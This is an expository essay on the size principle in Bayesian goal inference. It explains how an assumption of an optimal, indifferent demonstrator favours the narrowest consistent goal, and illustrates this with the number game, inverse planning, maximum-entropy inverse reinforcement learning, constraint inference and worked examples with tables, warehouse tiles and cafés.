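# The size principle in goal inference: why assuming an optimal demonstrator favours the narrowest consistent goal

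## Inferring a goal from behaviour, and the size principle

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. A passer-by does this when they see a stranger start running near a bus stop and conclude that the stranger wants to catch a bus. A robot has to do it when its only instruction is a person demonstrating the task. Much of the formal work on goal inference uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs given new evidence.

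Someone watches a woman lay the table on two evenings, and both times she puts down a plate and then a bowl. She may have wanted them in that order, or she may have just wanted both on the table and happened to pick up the plate first.

Inferring goals from behaviour is a practical problem in robotics. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that works out the rules of a task from examples of people doing it. One test case was setting a dinner table, where the program must infer, among other things, which steps have to come before others.

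Each evening's table-laying is a demonstration, a course of behaviour from which an observer infers a goal. The hypotheses are the goals the observer is willing to consider, and here there are two. The broad goal is to have both the plate and the bowl on the table, placed in either order. The narrow goal is to put down the plate and then the bowl. "Narrow" means only that the goal permits fewer behaviours, in this case one order instead of two.

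The prior is how plausible the observer finds each goal before seeing any demonstrations. Most people laying a table don't care about the order, so let the prior be 20% for the narrow goal and 80% for the broad one. The likelihood is the probability of the observed demonstrations if a given goal were the true one. If the woman insists on laying the plate before the bowl, she was certain to do so on both evenings, so the likelihood is 1. If she doesn't care about the order, suppose she starts with the plate half the time. The likelihood is then 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

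To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, X is the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The product of prior and likelihood is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the narrow goal and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for the broad one. The two products are equal, so each goal has a posterior of 50%. After two suppers, the observer's probability that the woman cares about the order has risen from 20% to 50%.

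Ratios are often easier to work with. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Here the ratio is 4, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become posterior odds of 4 to 4.

The observer's estimate changed only because of that 1/2. If the observer had asked only whether each goal was compatible with what the woman did, both goals would have had a likelihood of 1, and the estimate would have stayed at 20% after two suppers or two hundred. The choice of likelihood therefore matters a good deal. The psychology of concepts is the best place to see why, because it involves the same choice in a simpler form.

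### Learning a concept from examples that fit it

Tenenbaum (1999), in *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, an MIT doctoral thesis, asked how people learn a concept from one or a few examples. This is hard because the examples are often all positive. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, points out that parents say "look at the cute dog!" but are very unlikely to say "look at that non-dog".

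Demonstrations of a goal also usually lack negative examples. The woman with the plates never lays a table wrongly to show what she would object to. Positive examples alone can never contradict a hypothesis that is too broad. Every dog a child meets is also an animal, so the examples are consistent with "dog" meaning animal. The learner needs some reason other than contradiction to doubt the broad meaning.

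Tenenbaum's illustration is the number game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest, according to a simple concept such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees a few random examples of accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum ran the game with eight people. Given only 16, they were vague, rating 8 somewhat above 9 and 17 somewhat above 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other numbers near 1 for powers of two and near 0 for the rest. The examples don't logically require that concept, because all four are also even and below 80.

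What a player ought to conclude depends on where the examples came from. Under weak sampling, they arise independently of the concept and merely turn out to fit it. Someone pulls numbers out of a hat, say, and the program labels each one. The likelihood then registers consistency and nothing else:

P(X | h) = 1 if every example belongs to h, and 0 otherwise.

This is the observer who stayed at 20% for two hundred suppers.

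Under strong sampling, the examples come from inside the concept. A course chapter, *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, pictures someone reaching into the set h and taking out members at random. If the set has |h| members, each equally likely, then any particular one comes out with probability 1/|h|. For n independent draws the probabilities multiply:

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if every example belongs to h, and 0 otherwise.

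The size principle follows directly. Among hypotheses that fit the data, smaller ones get a higher likelihood, and the advantage multiplies with each example.

There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and fifty even numbers up to 100. A random draw produces 16 one time in six if the concept is "powers of two" and one time in fifty if it is "even numbers". Seeing 16 therefore favours "powers of two" by a ratio of 50/6, or about 8, and each further example that fits both concepts multiplies that ratio by another 50/6.

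| Examples seen | Likelihood under "powers of two" | Likelihood under "even numbers" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/6 | 1/50 | about 8 |
| 16, 8 | 1/36 | 1/2,500 | about 69 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 1/216 | 1/125,000 | about 580 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/1,296 | 1/6,250,000 | about 4,800 |

A player who first thought "even numbers" a hundred times more plausible than "powers of two" would end up favouring "powers of two" by about 48 to 1.

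Murphy works through the same calculation and explains the result as avoiding suspicious coincidences. If the concept were "even numbers", it would be surprising for four draws to include no numbers such as 6, 10 or 50. Under weak sampling the draws are just as surprising, but they are evidence about the hat rather than the concept.

*The Number Game & the Size Principle* includes a small version of the game with the numbers 1 to 30 and seven candidate rules, all equally plausible at the start. After the examples 10, 20 and 30, strong sampling gives "multiples of 10" a posterior of 0.99. Weak sampling gives "multiples of 10", "even numbers" and "all numbers" a third each, and seeing more multiples of 10 would never separate them.

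A player can predict whether a new number belongs without choosing a single rule, by adding up the posteriors of all the rules that contain that number. After the single example 10 in the miniature game, this gives 20 a probability of 0.81 under strong sampling: 0.625 from "multiples of 10", 0.125 from "even numbers" and about 0.06 from "all numbers".

Tenenbaum checked whether the model needs both the size principle and the averaging, by removing them one at a time. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that averaged over rules but ignored their size managed 74%; it coped well with single examples and then failed to sharpen up when more arrived. A version that kept the size principle but always bet everything on the smallest rule managed only 47%. (The game is still in use: Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large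 Language Models*, compared people with language models on 255 sets of examples.)

On its own, the size principle favours narrow concepts much too strongly. Murphy's example is "powers of two except 32", which has five members, so after 16, 8, 2 and 64 its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". The set containing only those four numbers has a likelihood five times that of "powers of two". If the player allows every set of numbers as a hypothesis, the one with the highest likelihood will always be the set of examples already seen.

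A sensible player avoids choosing these bizarre concepts by giving them very low prior probability. An observer at the supper table needs a similar prior, because the goal "lay the table exactly as on those two evenings, down to the angle of the spoon" fits both demonstrations perfectly and permits almost no other arrangement.

Murphy also calls the size principle a form of Ockham's razor. This is fair as long as size is understood as the number of members in a hypothesis, not the length of its description. For example, "powers of two except 32" has fewer members than "powers of two", but it is not simpler.

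### Goals as hypotheses

Put goals in place of concepts and behaviour in place of numbers, and the number game turns into goal inference. Psychologists call this inverse planning. Ordinary planning goes from a goal to a course of action. An observer with a model of how people plan can run it backwards, asking of each possible goal how probable it would have made the behaviour that actually occurred. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote this as Bayes' rule with the surroundings included:

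P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the rescaling works as before. (The third author is the Tenenbaum of the number game, so it is no accident that the machinery looks familiar.)

How much a movement reveals about a goal depends on the surroundings. Baker and colleagues used short animations in which a dot moves through a simple maze towards one of three marked spots, A, B or C. Their modelled agent incurs a small penalty for every step until it arrives, so it tends to take short routes. Suppose the dot goes round the end of a wall. If the wall is solid, the detour does little to distinguish A from B, because it is on the way to both. If the wall has a gap that offers a shorter route to B, the same detour makes B much less probable, because an agent heading for B would probably have used the gap.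 Human viewers' guesses shifted in the same way.

Baker and colleagues allowed for imperfect planning. A parameter called beta sets how reliably their modelled agent picks the better action. When beta is zero, the agent acts randomly, and as beta rises, its behaviour approaches optimal.

Inverse planning has since become what Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) call a "standard cognitive model" of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. In their example, from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer who knows that walking takes effort can conclude that Alice knew the Mexican truck was there and prefers it to the other two.

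Robots can use the same scheme. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person work on a construction that they see from different sides, and the robot has to infer which target the person has in mind. A language model generates plausible actions for each candidate target and compares them with what the person has done so far. The language model replaces the planner, but the logic is the same as in Baker and colleagues' work.

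Their formula has no term for size, though. In the number game, |h| entered the likelihood because the player knew that the examples were random members of the concept. An observer of behaviour is told nothing like this. The likelihood instead comes from a model of the demonstrator, the person being observed, so any advantage for smaller hypotheses must also come from that model.

In the supper-table example, the preference for the narrower goal came from the 1/2, which was the assumed probability of the woman choosing either order when her goal leaves the order open. An observer can arrive at this number without thinking about sampling, by assuming that she is an optimal demonstrator, someone who always picks one of the best behaviours for her goal, and that she has no favourite among equally good behaviours.

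So the size principle can enter goal inference through a model of how people act, even if nobody chose to include it. What effect does it have there, and can a few flawless demonstrations leave an observer confident that the woman wants something narrower than she does?

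## How assuming an optimal demonstrator penalises permissive goals

The 1/2 at the supper table is a special case of a general rule. Take any goal g and list every course of behaviour that achieves it as well as possible. Call this set O(g), and write |O(g)| for the number of behaviours in it. An optimal demonstrator never does anything outside the set. If she also has no favourite within it, she produces each member with the same probability, and because the probabilities must add up to one, that probability is 1/|O(g)|. For n independent demonstrations the probabilities multiply:

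P(ξ₁, …, ξₙ | g) = (1/|O(g)|)ⁿ if every demonstration belongs to O(g), and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ξ stands for one demonstration. This is the strong-sampling formula from the number game with O(g) in place of h.

A man crosses a warehouse floor made of square tiles. He makes ten moves, each one tile north, south, east or west, and finishes on a tile five east and five north of where he started. If his goal was to reach that tile in ten moves, any ordering of five moves east and five moves north would have achieved it. There are 252 such orderings, so each route has a likelihood of 1/252 under that goal.

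Now suppose a notice board stands beside the tile two east and two north of the start, and his route crossed that tile. Perhaps he wanted to pass the notice board on the way. Only 120 of the 252 routes do so, which gives his route a likelihood of 1/120 under this narrower goal. The likelihood ratio in favour of the narrower goal is 252/120, or 2.1. Yet he may never have noticed the board, and nearly half of all routes to his destination pass it anyway.

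The observer prefers narrow goals without being told to, because under each goal the probabilities of everything the man might do must sum to one. If a goal permits 252 routes, that total is divided among all of them, so each route gets less than it would if the goal permitted only 120. This constraint applies to any observer who assigns probabilities to behaviour.

However, optimality doesn't imply equal shares, which are a separate assumption. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that if an agent's actions don't affect its reward, an optimal agent could act at random or pick one action and repeat it forever. Suppose the woman at the supper table doesn't care about the order but starts with the plate nine times in ten, because the plates are in the nearer cupboard. Two plate-first suppers then have a likelihood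 of 0.81 under the broad goal, compared with 0.25 under equal shares, so they barely count against it.

Habits like this make some behaviours in O(g) more probable and others less, but the mean probability is always 1/|O(g)|. An observer who assumes indifference assigns every behaviour this mean, and so will sometimes mistake a habit for a goal.

### The normalising constant

Most programs that infer goals search for the reward function that best accounts for the demonstrations, without ever listing the optimal behaviours. A reward function assigns a score to what the demonstrator does or to the situations that result. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and searches for the behaviour.

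Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a widely used model of the demonstrator. Many probability distributions over paths will match the average features of the observed behaviour, such as how many miles a driver covers on motorways. Their model takes the most spread-out of these distributions, the one with maximum entropy, so that it implies no preference between paths beyond what the features require. The result is

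P(ξ | R) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(R), where Z(R) = Σ exp(R(ξ′)).

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of a path, and the sum runs over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward have equal probability, so the demonstrator is indifferent between equally good behaviours. Z is the normalising constant, or partition function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It is constant only across paths under a given reward function. It changes from one reward function to another, and the size penalty comes from that change.

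To see this, multiply the reward by beta, the reliability parameter from the maze experiments. Let R* be the highest reward that any path can earn, and divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(βR*). For an optimal path, this leaves

P(ξ | R) = 1 / ( |O(g)| + Σ exp(−β(R* − R(ξ′))) ),

where the sum now covers only the paths that fall short of the best. As beta grows, every term in that sum shrinks towards zero, and what remains is 1/|O(g)|. At lower values of beta, the near misses take a share of the probability too, so they also count towards the size.

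The penalty is easiest to isolate when the rewards are already known and only the prohibitions are in doubt. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case. A general model of a car might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, while the drivers under observation obey a limit of 100. Adding a constraint C to the model leaves the reward of every permitted path alone and deletes the forbidden paths from the sum in Z. For a set D of N demonstrations, none of which breaks the constraint, the likelihood is

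P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) × Π exp(R(ξ)).

The product on the right is the same for every constraint that permits the demonstrations. If all constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the most probable is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C). *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) arrives at the same rule. Scobee and Sastry also describe the rule as choosing the constraint that forbids as much as possible of what an unconstrained driver would probably have done, without forbidding anything the demonstrators did.

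This is a sensible way to infer a speed limit, but it is a little worrying because it favours the lowest limit consistent with the observed drives. Suppose the fastest of a handful of drives reached 93 km/h, and unconstrained drivers would sometimes have gone a bit faster. If 93 is among the candidate limits, it has a higher likelihood than 100.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the term. In its log-likelihood, each demonstration contributes its reward minus log Z, so the penalty is subtracted once per demonstration.

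### Goals that a behaviour either satisfies or violates

Some goals, such as the man reaching the tile, are either met or not, so they don't need a scale of rewards. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) calls such a goal a specification and defines it as the set of behaviours that satisfy it. The maximum-entropy likelihood for these goals has a simple form that needs only two numbers for each specification.

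Let s be the demonstrator's success rate, the probability that a demonstration satisfies the specification. Let r be the probability that random actions would satisfy it, and let p(ξ) be the probability that random actions would produce the observed behaviour ξ.

The satisfying behaviours must have a total probability of s, because that is what the success rate means. Nothing else distinguishes one of them from another, so the maximum-entropy distribution divides s among them in the proportions in which random actions would produce them. Of all the random attempts that happen to succeed, a fraction p(ξ)/r take the form ξ. Multiplying by s gives the likelihood of a success, and the same reasoning applied to the remaining 1 − s gives the likelihood of a failure:

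P(ξ | φ) = p(ξ) × s/r if ξ satisfies the specification φ,

P(ξ | φ) = p(ξ) × (1 − s)/(1 − r) if ξ violates it.

p(ξ) is the same for every specification, so it cancels when the observer compares two of them. A demonstration that satisfies a specification therefore supports that specification in proportion to s/r, where s is the demonstrator's success rate and r is the success rate of random action.

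On the warehouse floor, ten moves in four possible directions make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, and 252 of them end on the right tile. A random walker would get there about once in 4,161 attempts. If the man always succeeds, s is 1 and his walk has a weight of 4,161. Only 120 sequences satisfy the specification that also requires passing the notice board, so its weight is about 8,738. The second weight is 2.1 times the first, as before. The ratio is the same because, with a perfect demonstrator and equally likely sequences, the formula reduces to a constant times 1/|O(g)|.

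The formula is more general than a count, though. It measures size by the probability of success under random action, r, so behaviours that random action often produces add more to the size than those it almost never produces. A program can also estimate r without listing the behaviours, by simulating random actions and seeing how often they succeed. The formula also allows for failure. If the man reaches his tile only nine times in ten, each success has a weight of about 3,745 and each failure a weight of about 0.1.

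Suppose now that the observer sees many demonstrations, of which a fraction s succeed. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the specification, the average log-likelihood per demonstration is

s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability s to one that lands heads with probability r. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call it the information gain over random actions. For a demonstrator who never fails, it equals ln(1/r), or log₂(1/r) in bits. The gain is about 12 bits for reaching the tile and about 13.1 bits for reaching it by way of the notice board. It is zero for "Make ten moves", because a random walker always achieves that goal.

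On this reading, a specification explains behaviour well when the demonstrator reliably does something that random action would rarely do. If an archer hits the same small target every time, it is reasonable to think he was aiming at it. But the number of bits keeps increasing as the target shrinks, even when the observer shrinks it by drawing a smaller circle around where the arrow landed.

Oddly, the formula also gives a specification and its opposite the same score. "End anywhere except that tile" gets the same 12 bits as "end on that tile", because a man who always ends on the tile differs from a random walker by the same amount under either specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prevent this by requiring the demonstrator to do at least as well as random, so they give zero probability to any specification that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random actions would.

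Their paper then proves that the preference for narrowness has no exceptions within a nested family, a series of specifications in which each contains the one before. If the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the smallest always has the highest score. Adding behaviours to a specification can never make it harder to satisfy by luck, so as the specifications grow, r can only stay level or rise, and the information gain can only stay level or fall. Their model gives every specification that passes the better-than-random test the same prior probability, so the prior does not offset the smallest one's advantage.

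### Whole routes or single moves

The models so far treat the demonstrator as choosing an entire course of behaviour at once. Many others have him choose one action at a time. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such a model when they brought Bayes' rule to the inference of reward functions:

P(a | x, R) = exp(αQ*(x, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(x, a′)).

Here x is the demonstrator's current situation, a is an action, and the sum covers all actions available there. Q*(x, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking the action and then behaving optimally. The parameter α plays the same role as beta. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard model, and Baker and colleagues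 used a model of the same type for their mazes.

When α is very large, the demonstrator picks evenly among the best actions at each step. This gives a different measure of size than picking evenly among whole optimal trajectories. Suppose the demonstrator can go left or right, and there is one optimal way to complete the task after going left and three after going right. A demonstrator who chooses among whole trajectories takes each of the four with probability 1/4. A demonstrator who chooses one action at a time goes left half the time and right half the time, because both are equally good. The left trajectory then has probability 1/2, and the three on the right have probability 1/6 each.

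In the action-by-action model, the relevant size is the number of equally good actions at each step, multiplied together along the path the demonstrator took. The whole right-hand branch counts as a single alternative to going left, however many completions it contains. The next table gives the likelihood of the left trajectory under three goals.

| Optimal completions under the goal | Choosing whole trajectories | Choosing one action at a time |
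|---|---|---|
| One on the left, three on the right | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One on the left, one on the right | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One each on the left, in the middle and on the right | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The goal in the second row is a narrower version of the one in the first, with two of the right-hand completions ruled out. Seeing the demonstrator go left favours the narrower goal by two to one if he chooses whole trajectories, but favours neither goal if he chooses one action at a time. The order of the top and bottom rows even reverses, since the goal with three optimal trajectories ranks above the goal with four in the middle column but below it in the last.

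Under the action-by-action model, the narrower goal can't score lower than the broader one if all of its optimal behaviours are also optimal for the broader goal. At every step of the observed path, the narrower goal then has at most as many equally good actions. The model therefore never penalises such a goal for ruling out actions, but it gives no credit for ruling out actions at points the path never reaches.

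Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect. In their example, three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The action-based model gives the separate road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The same roads get different probabilities on the journey back from B to A. Ziebart and colleagues call this problem "label bias", a term from work on labelling sequences. It arises because the model compares a path only with the alternatives at each junction, not with paths that branched off earlier.

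The warehouse floor shows how large the distortion can be. If the man walks five tiles east and then five north, he has two good options at each of the first five moves and only one after that, so his route has a probability of 1/32. If he zigzags, alternating east and north, he has two good options at every move but the last, so the probability is 1/512. In the whole-route model, both routes have a probability of 1/252. The action-by-action model makes the L-shaped walk sixteen times as likely as the zigzag only because it passes through fewer tiles where he has a choice.

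Some evidence comes from GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to these records and tested them on 7,403 held-out trips. On average, the whole-path model's predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-based model. The whole-path model also gave the drivers' actual routes a better average log-probability, −6.85 against −7.91. If these are natural logarithms, a typical route was nearly three times as probable under the whole-path model. But each model had learned its own costs for turns and types of road, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the way of counting. Somebody laying a table may also choose differently from a taxi driver picking a route.

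A model that chooses one action at a time can avoid label bias. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use one in which the value of a situation is ln Σ exp(Q), a softened maximum that grows with the number of good ways to continue. In the left-or-right example, this makes going right worth ln 3 more than going left, so the demonstrator goes left with probability 1/4, as in the whole-trajectory model.

They adopted this model for a different reason. The original maximum-entropy model can go wrong when actions have uncertain results, because it lets the predicted choices depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. In their example, a wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The original model discounts this possibility, so it fails to predict that the agent will then correct its path. When every action has only one possible result, the two models agree.

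The effect of a goal's size therefore depends on whether having more good ways to continue makes an action more attractive. It shouldn't for a perfect planner who needs only one good route, but it might for someone who values keeping options open or who chooses a whole route before starting to walk. The mathematics can't determine which of these the demonstrator is.

### What the penalty is good for

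The size penalty solves a problem that inverse reinforcement learning had from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) ask which reward functions would make an observed policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) optimal. They find far too many and call this degeneracy a key issue.

The simplest permissive goal is a reward of zero for everything. Every possible behaviour is optimal under this reward, because the agent gains and loses nothing whatever it does. An observer who checks only whether behaviour is optimal for the proposed goal will therefore find that the zero reward fits perfectly. It would fit the man walking to his tile just as well if he walked in circles instead. As under weak sampling, no amount of data can count against it.

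The zero reward does very badly once the likelihood accounts for size. It permits all 1,048,576 ten-move sequences, so the man's walk has a likelihood of 1/1,048,576 under it, compared with 1/252 under "Reach that tile". One demonstration therefore favours the tile by 4,161 to 1, which equals the weight s/r. The action-by-action model also favours the tile, by 32,768 to 1 if he took the L-shaped route and by 2,048 to 1 if he zigzagged.

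These numbers again depend on equal shares, which here means assuming that a man who wants nothing would wander at random. If such men tend to walk in fairly straight lines, the evidence against the zero reward is weaker. The penalty also leaves some ambiguities. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviours are optimal, so an observer who assumes an optimal demonstrator can't tell the doubled version from the original. Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations.

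The penalty is easy to drop by accident, because normalising constants are hard to compute and there is a standard justification for ignoring them. According to *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), a robot can leave out the normalising constant Z if Z doesn't depend on the reward parameters, because it then cancels in Bayes' rule. If Z does depend on them, leaving it out makes the robot learn the wrong beliefs.

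Suppose a program adds one point to the reward of every tile on the warehouse floor. Every ten-move walk then earns ten more points, so exp(R) for the walk the man took rises by a factor of about 22,000. Z rises by the same factor, and the two increases cancel. They should cancel, because the extra points are no evidence of where he wanted to go. Without Z, the inflated reward would look 22,000 times better than the original. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers what a designer really wants from the reward function they wrote down, explains that its own normalising constant likewise keeps the inference from preferring rewards that only make every trajectory look better.

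Ramachandran and Amir's formula has this gap. Their probability for a single action includes a normalising constant that depends on the reward function. Their posterior over reward functions has only one overall constant, which they leave out, saying that their sampling method needs only ratios. Leaving it out would be fine if the constant were the same for every reward function.

Taken literally, with a uniform prior, the posterior they print is highest for a reward function that gives every state the maximum reward. This is the zero reward again with a constant added, so every behaviour is optimal under it. Their experiments recovered rewards well, so perhaps the code did not follow the formula exactly. Bajgar and colleagues write out the sum over actions, which keeps the penalty on permissive goals.

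Ng and Russell proposed dealing with degeneracy without probabilities, by choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, which gives every policy the same value. The rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise a program could increase the separation indefinitely by scaling them up (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

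In the supper table example, Ng and Russell's rule also chooses the narrower goal. If the woman only wants both things on the table, starting with the bowl is as good as starting with the plate, so the separation between her first move and the alternative is zero. If she wants the plate down before the bowl, starting with the bowl is a mistake, so the separation is positive.

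## Which behaviours count towards a goal's size

At the supper table, starting with the bowl would have been as good as starting with the plate, and on the warehouse floor all 252 routes were equally short. In cases like these, the observer can count every behaviour that achieves the goal. Usually, though, some ways of achieving a goal are slower or more expensive than others. An optimal demonstrator never chooses those, so they aren't in O(g) and don't add to the goal's size.

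Suppose a town has two cafés, A and B, and a student walks from the library to A. The narrow goal is to reach café A, and the broad goal is to reach any café. The broad goal allows two destinations instead of one, but her walk favours the narrow goal by two to one only if the two cafés are equally far from the library.

Suppose each café has one shortest route and the demonstrator minimises only distance. If A is nearer, an optimal demonstrator goes there with probability 1 under either goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about whether she would have settled for B. If the cafés are equally near, she goes to A only half the time under the broad goal, and the ratio is 2. If A is farther away, she never goes there under the broad goal. The likelihood under that goal is then 0, so the ratio is unbounded and a single walk to A rules the broad goal out.

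So the behaviour doesn't always favour the narrower goal. It can't favour the broad goal here either, because if walking to A is the shortest way to reach any café, it is also the shortest way to reach A. When it favours neither, the observer has to rely on the prior, and most people would probably start out thinking "any café" more likely.

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) models how people infer desires. In one example, Bob can get breakfast by cooking, by going to the café near his house or by going to a coffee shop that is out of his way. The model adds up the probability of his actions over all the ways of satisfying the desire, but gives less weight to the ways that take more effort. The paper's experiment used three locations and left out nearly all the cases that only one desire could explain, such as an agent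 going to the farthest location two days running. Even babies seem to take effort into account in this way. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) found that ten-month-olds infer how much someone values a goal from how much effort they spend to reach it.

Goals that look equally specific can also differ in size. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes an agent that can move only up, down, left or right. It has three possible destinations, one directly above it and one above and to each side. Its first step is up, which lies on a shortest path to all three. But every shortest path to the middle destination begins with that step, while the other two also have shortest paths that begin sideways. With equal priors, the middle destination is therefore the most probable.

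Not every model makes this distinction. The specification formula of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues weights a goal by s/r, the demonstrator's success rate divided by the success rate of random action, and doesn't account for distance or effort. Suppose random wandering ends at café A 3% of the time and at café B 1% of the time. If a student always succeeds, "café A" gets a weight of 1/0.03 and "any café" gets 1/0.04, a ratio of 4 to 3 in favour of the narrow goal. The formula favours the narrow goal even if A is the nearer café and she would have gone there with either goal. The observer could fix this by adding "by the shortest route" to both specifications.

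People sometimes walk to the farther café for no particular reason, so a ratio that jumps from 1 to infinity is too abrupt. Suppose the student's choice between the cafés is noisy, but once she has chosen she takes the shortest route. If A is a minutes away and B is b minutes away, a Boltzmann demonstrator who wants any café goes to A with probability

exp(−βa) / (exp(−βa) + exp(−βb)) = 1 / (1 + exp(βd)),

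where d = a − b is the extra distance to A. Under the narrow goal she goes to A for certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow goal is therefore 1 + exp(βd).

| Extra distance to A, in minutes | Ratio for an optimal demonstrator | Ratio when beta is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (A is nearer) | 1 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (A is farther) | unbounded | 8.4 |

Ramírez and Geffner's general formula gives the same result. It compares the optimal plan that includes the observed actions with the optimal plan that doesn't. For "any café", the two plans differ by d. Every plan for "café A" includes going to A, so that goal is what they call a "perfect predictor" of the walk.

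They acknowledge that their formula is limited because it compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't, without adding up equally good plans. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives those observations a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4. With four equally near cafés, it would favour "café A" over "any café" by 2 to 1, when counting all four plans gives 4 to 1.

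### Why the starting point matters

The student's walks from the library may reveal little about what she wants. If A is nearer and she is an optimal demonstrator, each walk has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is still 1 after a year of walks. If beta is instead 1 and A is two minutes nearer, ten walks give a combined ratio of only 3.6.

Suppose she sets out from the railway station, which is two minutes nearer to B. If she walks to A, that one walk gives a ratio of 8.4, more than the ten walks from the library combined. If she walks to B, she can't have had the narrow goal.

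Masters and Sardiña (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, show that when an agent moves around a map, an observer can rank the agent's possible destinations by probability from where the agent started and where she is now, without knowing the route she took.

An observer who can ask for demonstrations should therefore choose carefully where each one starts. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that does this. After each demonstration, the program updates the probabilities it assigns to different possible rewards, such as the rewards for crossing mud, water and lava in one example. It then calculates how much information to expect from a demonstration starting in each possible state, and requests the one expected to be most informative.

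The same calculation works for the cafés. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand and the student is optimal, a walk from the library gives 0 bits of information about the goal. A walk from a point midway between the cafés gives about 0.31 bits on average, and a walk from the station gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the goal.

Demonstrations from the places where the student's next move is hardest to predict are not always informative. As *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, several actions may be equally good under the true reward, and then the next move stays unpredictable however many times the observer has seen it. For example, an observer already convinced that the student wants any café still can't predict where she will go from the midpoint, but has nothing more to learn by sending her back there.

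Changing the surroundings can help in the same way as moving the student. If roadworks add five minutes to the walk from the library to A, the library becomes an informative place to start. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, used this idea in their experiments, combining four arrangements of the destinations with two types of wall so that viewers saw similar movements in different settings. The idea also applies to learning rewards. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, the rules by which actions change the situation, can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds algorithms for choosing which dynamics to try, so that the expert needs to give as few demonstrations as possible.

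### What else could she have done?

So far the observer has known that there are exactly two cafés. If there are more, each alternative to A adds its own term to the ratio, which becomes 1 + Σ exp(βdᵢ), where dᵢ is how much farther away A is than café i. With β = 1, a café five minutes farther away than A adds less than 0.01, so the observer can safely ignore it, but a café five minutes nearer than A adds about 148.

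Psychologists have often treated distance and number as separate kinds of evidence. Jara-Ettinger, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity to the Sampling Process Emerges From the Principle of Efficiency*, describe one type of account in which people's movements through space reveal what they like, and another in which uncommon choices reveal stronger preferences. The sum includes both kinds of evidence, because the number of cafés she passed up determines how many terms it has, and the distances determine how large those terms are.

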